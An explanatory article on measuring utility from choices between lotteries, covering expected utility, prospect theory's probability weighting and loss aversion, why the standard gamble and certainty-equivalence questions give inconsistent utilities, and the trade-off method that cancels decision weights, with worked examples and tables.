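# Measuring utility from choices between lotteries when people weight probabilities and fear losses

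## Lottery questions, expected utility and prospect theory

Measuring utility means assigning numbers to outcomes to show how much a person values each one. Economists, decision analysts and health researchers usually do this by asking about lotteries, which are options that yield one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, a doctor who wants to know how bad a patient finds chronic back pain can ask what risk of death the patient would accept to be rid of it. To turn the answer into a utility, the doctor needs a theory of how people choose between lotteries. The usual theory is expected utility, which values a lottery as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Experiments since the early 1950s have shown that people depart from this rule in regular ways. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward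 in 1979, describes the main departures: people weight probabilities unevenly, judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and give losses more weight than gains. Applying the expected-utility formula to these people's answers therefore produces incorrect utilities.

### What a lottery adds to a ranking

Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week at a nearby lake, and prefers the lake to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1, and 100, 99 and 1. On the second set of numbers, the lake is hardly better than home, and on the third it is nearly as good as Rome. Her ranking alone is not enough to distinguish between the three sets.

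One could ask her to rate the lake on a scale from 0 to 100. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, call this direct scaling and point out that her ratings need not be the numbers one should average when weighing risks. Even a person who followed expected utility perfectly might report a stretched version of her utilities.

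A lottery does separate the three sets of numbers. Write (x, p; y) for the lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Expected utility values it at

p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y),

where u is the utility function. Now offer her the lake for certain, or a lottery that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise, and look for the p at which she is indifferent. If 3, 2 and 1 are her utilities, that p is 0.5. If they are 100, 2 and 1, it is about 0.01, since she would give up the lake for a tiny chance of Rome. With 100, 99 and 1 it is about 0.99.

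Her answer determines only where the lake's utility lies between those of home and Rome. Adding a constant to all her utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every lottery comparison unchanged. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. An analyst can therefore choose any two outcomes, set one at 0 and the other at 1, and measure the rest.

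*Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) traces expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and then pays $2 if that took one flip, $4 if it took two, $8 if it took three, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, but Bernoulli thought most people would pay only a modest sum to play. He concluded that people average the utilities of the payoffs rather than the payoffs themselves. Economists of the early twentieth century made little use of this idea, partly because they wanted to work with rankings alone. Interest revived in 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on preferences between lotteries. Economists now call the resulting scale von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

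Starmer gives a version with three conditions. Ordering requires that the person can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences are not circular. Continuity requires that, for any three options she ranks best, middle and worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, provided that what she gets otherwise is the same in both cases.

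Continuity guarantees that the question about Rome and the lake has an answer. Independence makes that answer usable, because it allows us to replace each outcome in any lottery with the mix of the best and worst outcomes that she finds equally good. The lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. Most of the theory's testable content comes from independence, and most rival theories drop it.

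### The two standard questions

In a certainty-equivalence question the analyst fixes a lottery and looks for the sure outcome that is just as good. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, collected many such answers from 25 graduate students. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the median sure amount was $36. Treat that as one person's answer, and set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Expected utility then gives

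u($36) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

So $36 lies halfway between nothing and $100 in utility. By halving each interval in the same way, the analyst can trace the whole utility curve with a handful of questions. The sure amount that matches an even chance of $36 or nothing has utility 0.25, and the one that matches an even chance of $100 or $36 has utility 0.75.

A probability-equivalence question works the other way round. The outcomes stay fixed, and the analyst looks for the probability at which the lottery is as good as a sure outcome between its two prizes. Suppose a patient can live on with a chronic illness or accept a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. Set full health at 1 and death at 0. If the patient is indifferent when p is 0.9, then

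u(chronic illness) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Here the answer simply is the utility, which accounts for some of the method's appeal.

Decision analysts use both questions. They help clients make hard choices, often by drawing a tree of the possible consequences. Experts supply the probabilities on the branches, and the client supplies the utilities at the ends. Most applied decision analyses have been about health, according to Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*. Health economists call the probability-equivalence question the standard gamble, and use it to value states of health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, reports that its advocates consider it the gold standard for this purpose because decisions about health care nearly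 always involve risk and because the standard gamble, unlike rating scales and questions about trading years of life for better health, follows from the axioms of expected utility.

Both calculations assume that the person who answers is an expected-utility maximiser.

### Choices that no utility function fits

The best-known evidence against that assumption is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

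No assignment of utilities allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, taking the sure million implies that 1 > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.89, so u($5 million) must be less than 1.1. But taking the 10% chance implies that 0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11, so u($5 million) must also be more than 1.1.

Allais asked about hypothetical choices involving enormous sums, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with smaller sums and without stated probabilities. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000, and 53% made the combination of choices that violates independence. In a similar experiment, 98 Stanford students chose between bets of $10 and $30 on a football match, and one student in ten, drawn at random, was actually paid. The violating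 combination was again the most common, at 46%.

### Prospect theory for two outcomes

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory has become the usual one. It keeps the utility function and adds three components. A probability weighting function, written w+ for gains and w− for losses, converts each stated probability into its weight in the choice. A reference point, written ρ below, separates gains from losses. A loss aversion coefficient, λ, multiplies every loss of utility.

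Two-outcome lotteries need three formulas, which Bleichrodt and colleagues write so that λ stays separate from utility. In each formula, x is the better outcome, with probability p, and y is the worse.

If both outcomes are gains, the value of the lottery is

u(ρ) + w+(p) × [u(x) − u(ρ)] + [1 − w+(p)] × [u(y) − u(ρ)].

The terms in u(ρ) cancel, which leaves w+(p) × u(x) + [1 − w+(p)] × u(y). This is the expected-utility formula with w+(p) in place of p.

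If both outcomes are losses, the value is

u(ρ) − λ × w−(1 − p) × [u(ρ) − u(y)] − λ × [1 − w−(1 − p)] × [u(ρ) − u(x)].

The weighting function now applies to the probability of the worse outcome, and the milder loss gets whatever weight is left.

If x is a gain and y a loss, the value is

u(ρ) + w+(p) × [u(x) − u(ρ)] − λ × w−(1 − p) × [u(ρ) − u(y)].

In this mixed case two separate functions produce the two weights, and nothing forces them to add up to one.

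An outcome's decision weight is the weight its utility receives. It depends on the outcome's probability and on its rank among the other outcomes. The weighting starts from the best outcome for gains and the worst for losses, then moves toward the smaller ones. The 1979 version of prospect theory transformed each probability separately, which could imply that a person prefers a plainly worse option when lotteries have many outcomes. Weighting by rank removes this problem, though it makes little difference for the two-outcome lotteries in the standard questions.

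The formulas take the reference point as given. Tversky and Kahneman describe a framing stage, in which people decide what counts as a gain or a loss before they value anything, but concede that no formal theory of that stage exists. An analyst using prospect theory therefore has to assume a reference point for each respondent.

### The 1992 estimates

For the weighting function Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula with a single parameter:

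w+(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

and the same for w−, with a parameter δ in place of γ. When the parameter equals 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains and δ = 0.69 for losses, which give these weights:

| Stated probability | w+ (gains) | w− (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.294 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
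| 0.75 | 0.568 | 0.626 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, with the crossing point somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. The weighting curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Raising the chance of a gain from 0.99 to certainty adds 0.088 to its weight, more than half as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.75. This extra weight on certainty lets the theory account for the Allais choices. Under expected utility, no value of $5 million allows both choices. With the table's weights for gains and winning nothing as the reference point, anyone who values $5 million at between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million will make both.

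The estimates come from an experiment with 25 students, who each attended three one-hour sessions on different days for a flat fee of $25. A computer showed a lottery next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. The computer then showed seven new amounts, spaced more closely, to narrow down the point at which the student switched. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to each student's choices separately and took the median of each parameter.

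Some of the raw answers show the weighting even before a model is fitted. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance of $100 at only $78. With losses, attitudes to risk reversed. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for sure, and a 95% chance was as bad as losing $84. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed this fourfold pattern individually. Single answers were noisy, however. When students valued the same lottery again in another session, the correlation across students between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

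The estimate for loss aversion was λ = 2.25. It rests on a few problems with mixed outcomes, such as how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable. The median answer was $202, and the ratio was near two for the other stakes as well. (The fit is looser here than the much-quoted 2.25 might suggest. With all the median parameters in the formula, the predicted answer is about $274.)

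The utility function was only slightly curved. A gain of x dollars had a utility of roughly x^0.88, and losses followed the same power. On this account, most of the apparent caution in the students' answers comes from the probability weights and loss aversion. For example, the students valued an even chance of $100 at $36. Under expected utility, $36 then has a utility of 0.5. Under prospect theory, its utility is w+(0.5), or about 0.42, which is much nearer to the 0.36 it would have if utility were proportional to money.

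These are medians from a few students at two Californian universities. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic, and they trusted the qualitative pattern more than the parameters. The weighting formula fits well for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, people may either exaggerate a tiny chance or ignore it. Later experiments produced similar medians for the weighting function, but Bleichrodt and colleagues note that individuals varied widely.

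### Weights without a reference point

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, is a simpler theory that also replaces probabilities with weights. Prospect theory adopted its method of weighting. Rank-dependent utility has one weighting function and no reference point, so it applies the formula for gains, w(p) × u(x) + [1 − w(p)] × u(y), to every two-outcome lottery, even if the person sees some outcomes as losses. Prospect theory reduces to rank-dependent utility when λ is 1 and w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p), and to expected utility if the weights also equal the probabilities.

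Tversky and Kahneman's data are evidence against both restrictions. If w+(0.5) is about 0.42, the condition on w− requires w−(0.5) to be about 0.58, but they estimated it at 0.45. By their estimates, all 25 students gave a 50% chance a weight below 0.5 for both gains and losses, which the rank-dependent condition rules out.

They also tested the reference point more directly. In one problem, the students chose the x that made an even chance of −$50 or x as attractive as an even chance of −$20 or $50. The first gamble's worse outcome is $30 lower, and the median student wanted its better outcome to be $62 higher in return. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, which removed all the losses. The worse outcome was still $30 lower, but the median student asked for only $29 in return. If only final amounts mattered, it would take a very strangely bent utility function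 to explain why adding $70 changed the answer so much.

When every outcome in a question is clearly a gain, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory give the same formula, so an analyst who asks only such questions can use rank-dependent utility and ignore λ.

### Describing and advising

These results don't show that analysts should stop using expected utility, because it can serve as a normative theory as well as a descriptive one. Descriptive decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) defines it, concerns the choices people are disposed to make, while normative theory concerns the choices they ought to be disposed to make. Allais's respondents provide evidence about what people are disposed to choose. Someone who finds independence compelling as a principle can regard their answers as mistakes, like those people make in arithmetic.

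Decision analysis needs both a prescriptive and a descriptive theory, but in practice it has used expected utility for both. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, separate the two uses. Finding the best option for a client, given her utilities, is prescriptive, but inferring those utilities from her answers is descriptive and requires a theory that fits how she actually answers. Wakker and Deneffe had made the same point five years earlier. They considered expected utility still the dominant standard for good decisions, but called eliciting utilities "a descriptive activity".

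An analyst who mistakes the effect of probability weighting for utility can give bad advice. Suppose a client's utility for money is proportional to the amount at small stakes, and she weights probabilities as in the table. Asked what sure sum she values as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing, she says $42. The analyst assumes expected utility and records u($42) = 0.5. Later she has to choose between $45 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Since $45 is worth more than $42, the analyst puts its utility above 0.5 and recommends taking it. But its utility to her is 0.45, and the expected utility of the lottery is 0.5, so by the analyst's own standard she should take the lottery.

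Without advice, the client would also have taken the $45, because she gives an even chance a weight of only 0.42. Correcting her answer therefore means advising her against that choice, and people who reject expected utility as a standard will object. The correction also assumes that the u in prospect theory's formulas, once the analyst has removed the weights and λ, is the same u that should be used to calculate expected utility. No single answer can test this assumption. Bleichrodt and colleagues make it explicitly, treating u as the intrinsic utility of an outcome and assuming that it stays the same when the reference point moves.

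## How the standard questions go wrong

The client from the earlier example has utility proportional to money and weights probabilities like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. In this example, she is also as averse to losses as that student, with λ = 2.25. On a scale where u($x) = x/100 for amounts between $0 and $100, her true utility for $50 is 0.5. An analyst who knows none of this asks her a certainty-equivalence question and a probability-equivalence question, and applies the expected-utility formula to both answers. The analyst gets two different utility curves, and both wrongly suggest that extra money matters less to her the more she has.

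### One woman, two curves

In the certainty-equivalence question, she again says that $42 is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the analyst records u($42) = 0.5 instead of the correct 0.42. If she judges both outcomes relative to zero, loss aversion plays no part, and probability weighting causes the whole error.

The sure amount gets a weight of exactly 1, while the 50% chance of $100 gets a weight below 0.5. Wakker and Deneffe call this overvaluation of sure outcomes relative to risky ones the "certainty effect". They expect it in both standard questions, since both compare a lottery with a sure outcome.

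In the probability-equivalence question, the analyst offers $50 for sure and asks what chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, would be as good. Suppose she treats the $50 as already hers. Winning would then gain her $50, and losing would cost her $50. By the formula for mixed outcomes, the lottery is as good as the sure $50 when

w+(p) × 0.5 = λ × w−(1 − p) × 0.5.

The halves cancel, so w+(p) must equal 2.25 times w−(1 − p). This holds when p is about 0.79, since w+(0.79) is 0.60 and w−(0.21) is a little over 0.26. She gives that p as her answer, and the analyst records u($50) = 0.79.

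Switching off each departure in turn shows how much it contributes:

| Departures at work | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 | Chance of $100 as good as a sure $50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 0.50 |
| Probability weighting only | $42 | 0.53 |
| Loss aversion only | $50 | 0.69 |
| Both | $42 | 0.79 |

Most of the error in the probability-equivalence answer comes from loss aversion, which on its own raises the answer by 0.19. Weighting on its own adds only 0.03, because at even odds the gain and the loss get similar weights (0.42 and 0.45). Together they raise the answer by 0.29, more than the sum of their separate effects. Loss aversion makes her ask for a high chance of winning, and at high chances she underweights the likely gain and overweights the unlikely loss, so she asks for an even higher chance.

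If the analyst keeps halving the utility interval with even-chance lotteries, she gives answers of about $18, $42 and $66, which the analyst assigns utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the analyst instead asks probability-equivalence questions about $25, $50 and $75, her answers imply utilities of 0.42, 0.79 and 0.95. Her true utility is a straight line, but the curves through both sets of points flatten as the amounts grow, the second much more than the first.

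### Why the reference point moves

Probability weighting alone cannot make the two questions disagree. Suppose she kept zero as her reference point when the analyst offered her the sure $50. She would then answer with the probability p at which w+(p) = 0.5, which is 0.65. If the analyst later asked what sure amount was as good as a 65% chance of $100, she would say $50. Both answers give u($50) = 0.65, although the correct value is 0.5.

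Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested for this kind of consistency in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. They asked people a certainty-equivalence question and later a probability-equivalence question based on the answer, or the same pair in the opposite order. If people take a weighted average of utilities, with or without transformed probabilities, the second answer should match the figure in the first question. The woman in the example fails this test when her reference point moves. She says $42 is as good as an even chance of $100, but when the analyst offers her $42 for sure, she asks for a 70% chance of $100 in exchange.

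The people in Hershey and Schoemaker's four experiments were inconsistent in the same direction. *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility* (Morrison, 1998) reports that four groups each answered four pairs of questions, covering both gains and losses. In all 16 cases people took less risk in the probability-equivalence question than in the certainty-equivalence question, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A 1982 study by Hershey and colleagues had found a similar gap between people who answered one question and people who answered the other.

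Hershey and Schoemaker found that random errors can bias the answers, but not in the pattern they observed. They also simulated five other causes, including anchoring on a number in the question, anticipated regret and deliberate misreporting, none of which could produce the pattern alone. A shift in the reference point did fit the pattern. On this account, people who face a sure outcome and a lottery see the lottery as a chance of gaining or losing relative to the sure outcome, and loss aversion then makes them more cautious.

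Bleichrodt and colleagues conjecture more generally that people who have to adjust one option until it matches another take an outcome of the fixed option as their reference point. In a probability-equivalence question, the fixed option is the sure outcome, so that would be the reference point. In a certainty-equivalence question, the fixed option is the lottery, so either of its two outcomes could be the reference point. If the woman uses $0, she answers $42. If she uses $100, both options consist of losses, so λ cancels and she answers about $55, which would make her utility curve appear to steepen. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite earlier health data suggesting that people use the worse outcome, which was death in those questions. The $42 answer depends on the woman doing the same.

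Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, tested directly whether the starting option affects the answer. Twenty-eight students at the University of Nottingham imagined a road injury, such as the loss of a leg, and a treatment that would either cure it or kill them. They stated the risk of death that would make it hardest to choose between the treatment and living with the injury. The treatment with that risk then became the fixed option in a certainty-equivalence question. A week later, for each question, the students chose between the starting option and their own answer. If they had valued the two equally, they should have been indifferent on average.

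The students tended to prefer their own answers, as though they had demanded too much in exchange for the starting option. In the probability-equivalence questions, 59 of 112 choices favoured the student's own answer and 31 favoured the starting option. In the certainty-equivalence questions, 78 of 100 favoured the student's own answer and 5 favoured the starting option. Ten of the 12 comparisons were significant, including a third set that compared the original injury with the student's last answer. Morrison attributes this to an endowment effect, a tendency to value something more once one has it. A liking for certainty could also explain the certainty-equivalence result, where the student's own answer was the sure outcome, but it would have worked against the probability-equivalence result, where the student's own answer was the lottery.

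Hershey and Schoemaker considered an endowment effect and rejected it. They apply the shift in reference point to the probability-equivalence question. Morrison thinks an endowment effect distorts answers to both the probability-equivalence and certainty-equivalence questions. People ask for too good a lottery in exchange for a sure outcome, and for too good a sure outcome in exchange for a lottery. If so, people answering a certainty-equivalence question compare the sure outcome with the whole lottery rather than with its worst outcome. Sprenger (2015), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, supports the idea that a lottery can serve as a reference point. In two experiments, people's attitudes to risk depended on whether the reference point was certain or risky. The formulas of prospect theory assume that the reference point is a single outcome, and Bleichrodt and colleagues say it is unclear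 how probability weighting should work when the reference point is a lottery.

There is good evidence that answers shift with the option people start from, but weaker evidence that loss aversion causes the shift or that λ explains its size. The economist Jonathan Chapman and coauthors surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 US adults, with real incentives, and compared what people would pay for a lottery with what they would accept to give it up. The gap between a person's two prices was unrelated to that person's measured loss aversion.

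### Replacing the sure outcome with a lottery

Even if an analyst asks only certainty-equivalence questions, the utility curve depends on the probabilities those questions use. The true utility of $18 to the woman is 0.18. She finds $18 as good as an even chance of $42 or nothing, and since the analyst has already given $42 a utility of 0.5, $18 gets 0.25. But she also finds $18 as good as a 9% chance of $100, so an analyst who asked about that lottery would give $18 a utility of 0.09.

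McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *"Lottery Equivalents"*, criticised the standard methods for this dependence on the probability and connected it with the certainty effect. They also objected that analysts often build each question from the previous answer, which can magnify an early error, and that the range of outcomes and the reference point keep changing. They proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries. In their lottery-equivalent method, the analyst looks for two simple lotteries, (X, p; 0) and (x, q; 0), that the person finds equally good. Setting u(0) = 0, expected utility gives p × u(X) = q × u(x), and therefore

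u(x) / u(X) = p / q.

In this method, neither option is certain, and no question depends on an earlier answer. Its proposers had only slight experimental evidence of their own, which came from nine people answering questions about hypothetical money, according to *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010).

Wakker and Deneffe point out that the method reduces the effect of probability weighting without eliminating it. With the 1992 parameters, the remaining error is large. Suppose the analyst asks the lottery-equivalent question of what chance of $100 is as good as a 50% chance of $50. Under expected utility the woman should say 0.25. But w+(0.5) is 0.42, and the chance of $100 needs only half that weight, so she says about 0.13. The analyst then calculates u($50) = 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26, which is 0.24 too low, whereas the probability-equivalence question gave a value 0.29 too high.

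Real respondents may do better than this, depending on what causes the certainty effect. If people weight probabilities more or less correctly but especially like sure things, removing the sure outcome solves most of the problem. If the effect comes from a weighting function that also inflates small probabilities, that inflation remains after the sure outcome is removed.

Andreoni and Sprenger tried to distinguish between these explanations with 76 undergraduates in San Diego. A typical question described a lottery that paid $10 with probability p and $30 otherwise, and asked what probability q of winning $30, with nothing otherwise, would be equally good. Expected utility predicts that q falls linearly as p rises, while the usual weighting function predicts that q falls faster and faster as p approaches 1. The answers followed a straight line over most of the range. When p was 0.95 or higher,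 about 40% of the students departed from the line, but in a way that contradicted the weighting function. Thirty-eight percent valued the smaller prize for certain above a lottery that paid either that prize or a larger one.

The same students also answered certainty-equivalence questions, and their answers as a group showed the familiar probability weighting. Andreoni and Sprenger traced this pattern to the students who had made the implausible choices near certainty. They concluded that a direct preference for certainty described the data more simply than prospect theory. If they are right, the calculation that gave $50 a utility of 0.26 makes lottery equivalents look worse than they are.

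Bleichrodt and colleagues provide further evidence from health. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, each using a different method. Three methods compared a sure outcome with a lottery, and the other two compared two lotteries. The students valued two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. In the probability-equivalence session, they considered a lottery between living the same number of years in full health and dying immediately. They stated the chance of full health that made the lottery as good as living in the state. In a later certainty-equivalence question, they saw the lottery with that chance and stated how many years in the state would be as good. Expected utility predicts the original 13, 24 and 38 years, but the median answers for the milder state were 17, 27 and 42.

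These answers show the same inconsistency that Hershey and Schoemaker found, and they fit a reference point that moves from the sure health state to death. When Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed expected utility and counted every year equally, the methods with a sure outcome also gave higher utilities than the methods that compared lotteries. The median utilities differed by up to 0.39.

The two methods that compared lotteries gave similar utilities under the same assumptions. Both started from a 35% chance of living in the health state, with death otherwise. In one, the students matched this lottery with a chance of full health, and their median answers were between 13% and 17%. In the other, they kept the chance at 35% and adjusted the years in full health, so the probability weights cancelled. If the students had overweighted chances of 10% to 20% as much as the 1992 parameters imply,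 the method that varied the chance should have given lower utilities. It did not, which is encouraging for lottery equivalents, but the agreement disappeared when Bleichrodt and colleagues allowed later years to count for less instead of counting every year equally. They declined to recommend expected utility for these methods based on this experiment alone.

Differences between procedures can be large enough to change medical decisions. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán, who assumed expected utility and found that the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure. Curing someone for a year is worth 0.52 of a year in full health if the utility is 0.48, but only 0.20 if it is 0.80. The same treatment would therefore appear 2.6 times as beneficial under one procedure as under another.

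### The effect of the response scale

Prospect theory leaves out a bias called scale compatibility, in which people give more weight to a feature of an option when they have to answer in the same units. They focus more on probabilities when they must state a probability, and more on money when they must state a sum of money.

Wakker and Deneffe found that respondents were most cautious in probability-equivalence questions, and they suggest scale compatibility as one reason. People who focus on the probabilities may find the lottery's uncertainty harder to ignore and so ask for a better chance of winning. Bleichrodt and colleagues think the bias could go either way. A patient who focuses on the chance of death will want a safer treatment, but one who focuses on the chance of a cure may accept a riskier one.

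To limit the bias, Bleichrodt and colleagues had the students in Murcia reach every answer through a series of choices. In a third method with a sure outcome, the students kept the chance of success they had stated in the probability-equivalence session and adjusted the years in full health that the lottery offered. Expected utility predicts that they would return to the original 13, 24 and 38 years, and so does prospect theory, because the sure outcome is the reference point in both sessions. For the milder state, however, the median answers were 17, 28 and 46 years. Bleichrodt and colleagues could not explain this with any of the theories they tested, and they name scale compatibility as a possible cause.

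## Running the trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method to work even when people's answers are biased. The analyst asks a series of questions so similar that a bias should affect every answer in the same way. The analyst then derives utilities from comparisons between answers, rather than from any single answer, so that the bias cancels.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses an event, two gauge outcomes r and R, and a starting outcome x0. (Wakker and Deneffe call r and R reference outcomes, but they are unrelated to the reference point in prospect theory.) Suppose the event is that a fair coin lands heads, the gauge outcomes are $25 and $64, and the starting outcome is $100.

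In the first question, the client compares two lotteries on the same coin toss. One pays $100 on heads and $64 on tails. The other pays only $25 on tails but more on heads, and the client says how much it must pay on heads to be just as good. That amount is x1. In symbols, the client is indifferent between

(x1, p; r) and (x0, p; R).

For the second question, the analyst replaces $100 with x1 and changes nothing else. One lottery now pays x1 on heads and $64 on tails, and the client states the amount x2 that the other must pay on heads to make up for paying only $25 on tails. The analyst continues this way until the amounts cover the range of interest. The amounts x0, x1, x2 and so on form a standard sequence, meaning they are equally spaced in utility.

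*A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2004) explains the idea without algebra. In its example, a person is just willing to accept $0 instead of $100 if one candidate wins an election, in return for $310 instead of $200 if the other wins. She is also just willing to make the same sacrifice in return for $520 instead of $400. Both improvements exactly offset the same sacrifice and depend on the same event, so it is natural to conclude that going from $200 to $310 is as good for her as going from $400 to $520.

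### Why the weights cancel

Under expected utility, the first answer in the trade-off method implies

p × u(x1) + (1 − p) × u(r) = p × u(x0) + (1 − p) × u(R).

Moving the terms for heads to one side and those for tails to the other gives

p × [u(x1) − u(x0)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)].

The second answer gives

p × [u(x2) − u(x1)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by p leaves

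u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0).

The value of p made no difference, as long as it was above zero and the same in both questions. Now replace p and 1 − p with any two positive decision weights, s for heads and t for tails. The two answers then imply

s × [u(x1) − u(x0)] = t × [u(R) − u(r)]

s × [u(x2) − u(x1)] = t × [u(R) − u(r)],

and s cancels just as p did. The weights don't need to match the probabilities or add up to one, and the analyst never has to find out what they are. If the sequence has n steps, the analyst can set u(x0) = 0 and u(xn) = 1, and the utility of xj is then j/n.

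This derivation covers several theories. *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025) describes how psychologists had long favoured a formula that weights each probability separately, so that s is w(p) and t is w(1 − p). In Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, t is 1 − w(p), but the trade-off method gives the same utilities under both theories.

Because the weights cancel, the analyst can also use an event whose probability nobody knows, such as the success of an operation or a rise in the stock market. The client's view of how likely the event is, and any excessive hope or fear about it, will change s and t and therefore the amounts the client states, but those amounts remain equally spaced in utility. Wakker and Deneffe also allow purely verbal descriptions of probability. The analyst can tell the client that one outcome will "probably" happen, without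 knowing what chance the client associates with the word, if the client gives it the same weight every time.

Scale compatibility should cancel in the same way. The client adjusts a payment on heads in every question, which may make him focus too much on heads, but the extra attention then amounts to a larger s throughout. In a probability-equivalence question, by contrast, the same bias directly distorts the recorded utility.

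### Ramsey and the Stanford experiment

The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined a way to measure utility from choices between gambles in an essay published in 1931. In 1954, two philosophers and a psychologist at Stanford turned the idea into an experiment with small amounts of real money. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) present their experiment as an improvement on one that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had run at Harvard.

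Mosteller and Nogee asked people to accept or refuse gambles and calculated utilities from the stated odds. Davidson and colleagues objected that almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so any liking or dislike of gambling itself would distort the results as much as possible. They also objected to the assumption that people's expectations match the objective probabilities. By then, several psychologists had shown that people distort even simple probabilities, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

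The Stanford group therefore relied mainly on choices between two gambles. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for four more amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5, so that the six amounts would be equally spaced in utility. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) gives axioms under which such choices measure utilities and subjective probabilities separately.

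Their method needs an event that the person treats as exactly as likely as not. To find one, the experimenter checks that the person doesn't mind which prize goes with the event and which goes with its opposite. If an even chance of X or x is then as good as an even chance of Y or y, the two halves cancel and

u(X) − u(Y) = u(y) − u(x).

Wakker and Deneffe point out that this calculation still depends on the weight being one half. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.42 to the better outcome of any even chance and 0.58 to the worse. She doesn't care if the prizes are swapped, so the event passes the check. But if X is the best of four gains and x the worst, the difference in utility between X and Y is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, times the difference between y and x. The experimenter would record the two differences as equal. The trade-off method avoids this error because it compares two differences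 that depend on the same event and have the same weight.

Wakker and Deneffe mention another remedy. In 1995, Tversky and the psychologist Craig Fox asked certainty-equivalence questions about a one-in-three chance, since people on average give that probability roughly the right weight. This removes the distortion for the average person but still gives the wrong utilities for someone whose weights are unusual.

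Analysts were already using a similar step-by-step procedure, the "saw-tooth" method, to compare options that differ in several attributes, such as a car's price and fuel consumption. Wakker and Deneffe applied it to risk by treating the outcome under each event as a separate attribute.

### An example with a curved utility function

Suppose the utility of $x to a client is √x, and he gives a weight of 0.42 to the better outcome of an even chance. The gauge outcomes are again $25 and $64, whose utilities are 5 and 8, and the starting outcome is $100, whose utility is 10. Heads always brings the better outcome in these questions, so his first answer satisfies

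0.42 × [√x1 − 10] = 0.58 × [8 − 5].

This makes √x1 about 14.14, so he says about $200. Each later answer is also 4.14 units of utility above the one before. The table compares his answers with those of someone who has the same utility function but gives an even chance its correct weight of 0.5.

| | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, weight 0.42 | $100 | $200 | $334 | $503 | $706 |
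| Its utility, √x | 10 | 14.1 | 18.3 | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| Amount, weight 0.5 | $100 | $169 | $256 | $361 | $484 |
| Its utility, √x | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

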